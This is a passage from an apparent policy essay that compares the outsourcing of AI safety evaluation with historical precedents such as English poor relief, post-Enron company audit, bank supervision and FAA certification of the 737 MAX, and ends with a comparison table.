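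England's long trial and error is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Parliament could spend sixty years revising the poor law, but AI legislators probably cannot take that long. Legislating in haste is also dangerous, as the settlement law of 1662 showed. A legislature could act quickly and limit the damage by making the law expire on a set date unless renewed, and by letting an agency update the tests without a new act.

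Finally, a developer could move its headquarters or train its models in another country, whereas monasteries and farmers could not move their land to avoid the king's survey or the poor rate. This mobility weakens the case that a levy on developers would be as dependable as the poor rate.

The threat to leave is easy to exaggerate, though. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever its headquarters are, so a developer can avoid the Act only by giving up European customers. Companies do sometimes hold products back. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. A country with a much smaller market would have less power to make developers comply.

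### Technology firms as an established church

*AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture*, by Isaac May (Canopy Forum, 2025), notes that the legal scholars Claudia Haupt and Margaret Hu have also compared technology firms with churches, discussing a separation of "tech and state" and viewing the firms as akin to a religious establishment. The natural remedy for an establishment is to put distance between it and the government. Moving AI evaluation into public hands would require officials and developers to work closely, so this comparison and the one with social services can support opposite policies. Someone who accepted both might favour public evaluators that don't depend on developers for staff or free computing.

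May's own argument, which is about beliefs, is that effective altruism and related movements meet a legal test for religion, and that policymakers should treat their advice on AI as they would advice from a religious group.

*From Gods to Google* (2025), in the Yale Law Journal, is more relevant to evaluation. It argues that American court rulings in favour of religious speakers created rights that logically extend to technology firms, which makes those firms harder to regulate. If this is right, a developer might use the same rights to challenge a law requiring it to publish its safety framework. But none of these three comparisons involves a service moving from one provider to another.

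### Company audit, bank supervision and aviation

Three other precedents resemble AI evaluation more closely on most of the five differences.

The first is company audit. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies selling new securities to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. Senators considered using government auditors instead, and one asked Arthur Carter, the head of New York's accountants' society, who audited the auditors. Carter replied that their conscience did, and he argued for leaving the work with private firms.

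The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling most such services to the companies they audit. It also required a committee of the company's independent directors to choose the auditor, though the company still pays for the audit. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, funded mostly by a levy on listed companies, to inspect audit firms.

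In 46 per cent of the audits the board inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many riskier audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower, but inspectors were still finding serious faults two decades after the reform. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Stein and colleagues add that Enron's auditors withheld information, and recommend that public bodies have access to what auditors learn as well as to the companies' own records.

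Bank supervision is a stronger model for access. Federal examiners stationed in the largest American banks can legally look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, as the king's commissioners could question the clergy in 1535. The examiners can also order a bank to change its practices.

Even so, bank supervisors can miss things or fail to act. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London, although its main federal supervisor had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had kept important information about the trades from them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not made the bank move quickly enough to fix the ones they found. More access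 would not have helped much in that case, because the supervisors already knew about many of the problems.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. At Boeing, a little over 40 FAA staff supervised about 1,500 such employees. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to these Boeing employees. During development, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

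In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, whose results a House committee later published, 39 per cent of the certifying employees who responded reported undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who could do this work. Stein and colleagues find that in aviation and several other industries, public bodies learned from continued access to information, wrote more standardised guidelines, and over time let private auditors do more of the work. The 737 MAX shows why a public body should keep enough experts to recognise when a supposedly routine change isn't routine.

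The table compares the precedents on the five differences and on whether the old provider gave up the work.

| | English poor relief | Company audit | Bank supervision | Aircraft certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the old provider or company create the risk? | Mostly not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can outsiders do the job without its help? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can the work hold up its business? | No | Yes, if the auditor will not sign | Yes, if supervisors restrict the bank | Yes, if the FAA withholds a certificate |
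| How fast does the subject change? | Over generations | Yearly accounts, under familiar rules | Daily | Over years |
| Can it move away? | No | It can sell its shares elsewhere | It can move some business | It still needs approval where it sells |
| Did it give up the work? | Yes | No, it still keeps its own books | No, it still manages its own risks | No, it took on work from the state |

Company audit, as reformed after Enron, is the best overall guide to auditing AI developers. It uses private firms, public rules and a public overseer, as the proposals for licensed verifiers would, and decades of experience have shown what goes wrong when a company pays its own auditor. Bank supervision is a better guide to embedded evaluators, if the law gives them a right to be inside the company similar to the one bank supervisors have. But both precedents rely on agreement about what to measure, which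 AI lacks. Accountants mostly agree on what accurate accounts look like, while AI researchers have no agreed measure of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

The church case is the only one of these precedents in which the underlying work moved to a new provider. Churches had treated poor relief, schooling and nursing as their own duty before the state took on these services. The case can therefore help with questions that hardly come up in company audit, such as who trains the new staff, whether experienced people move with the work, and how much the old provider continues to do. These questions matter little if an external body only checks a developer's tests, but a great deal if it takes over the testing. A public body might do that for biological weapons, and the developer's biologists could then move to other work.
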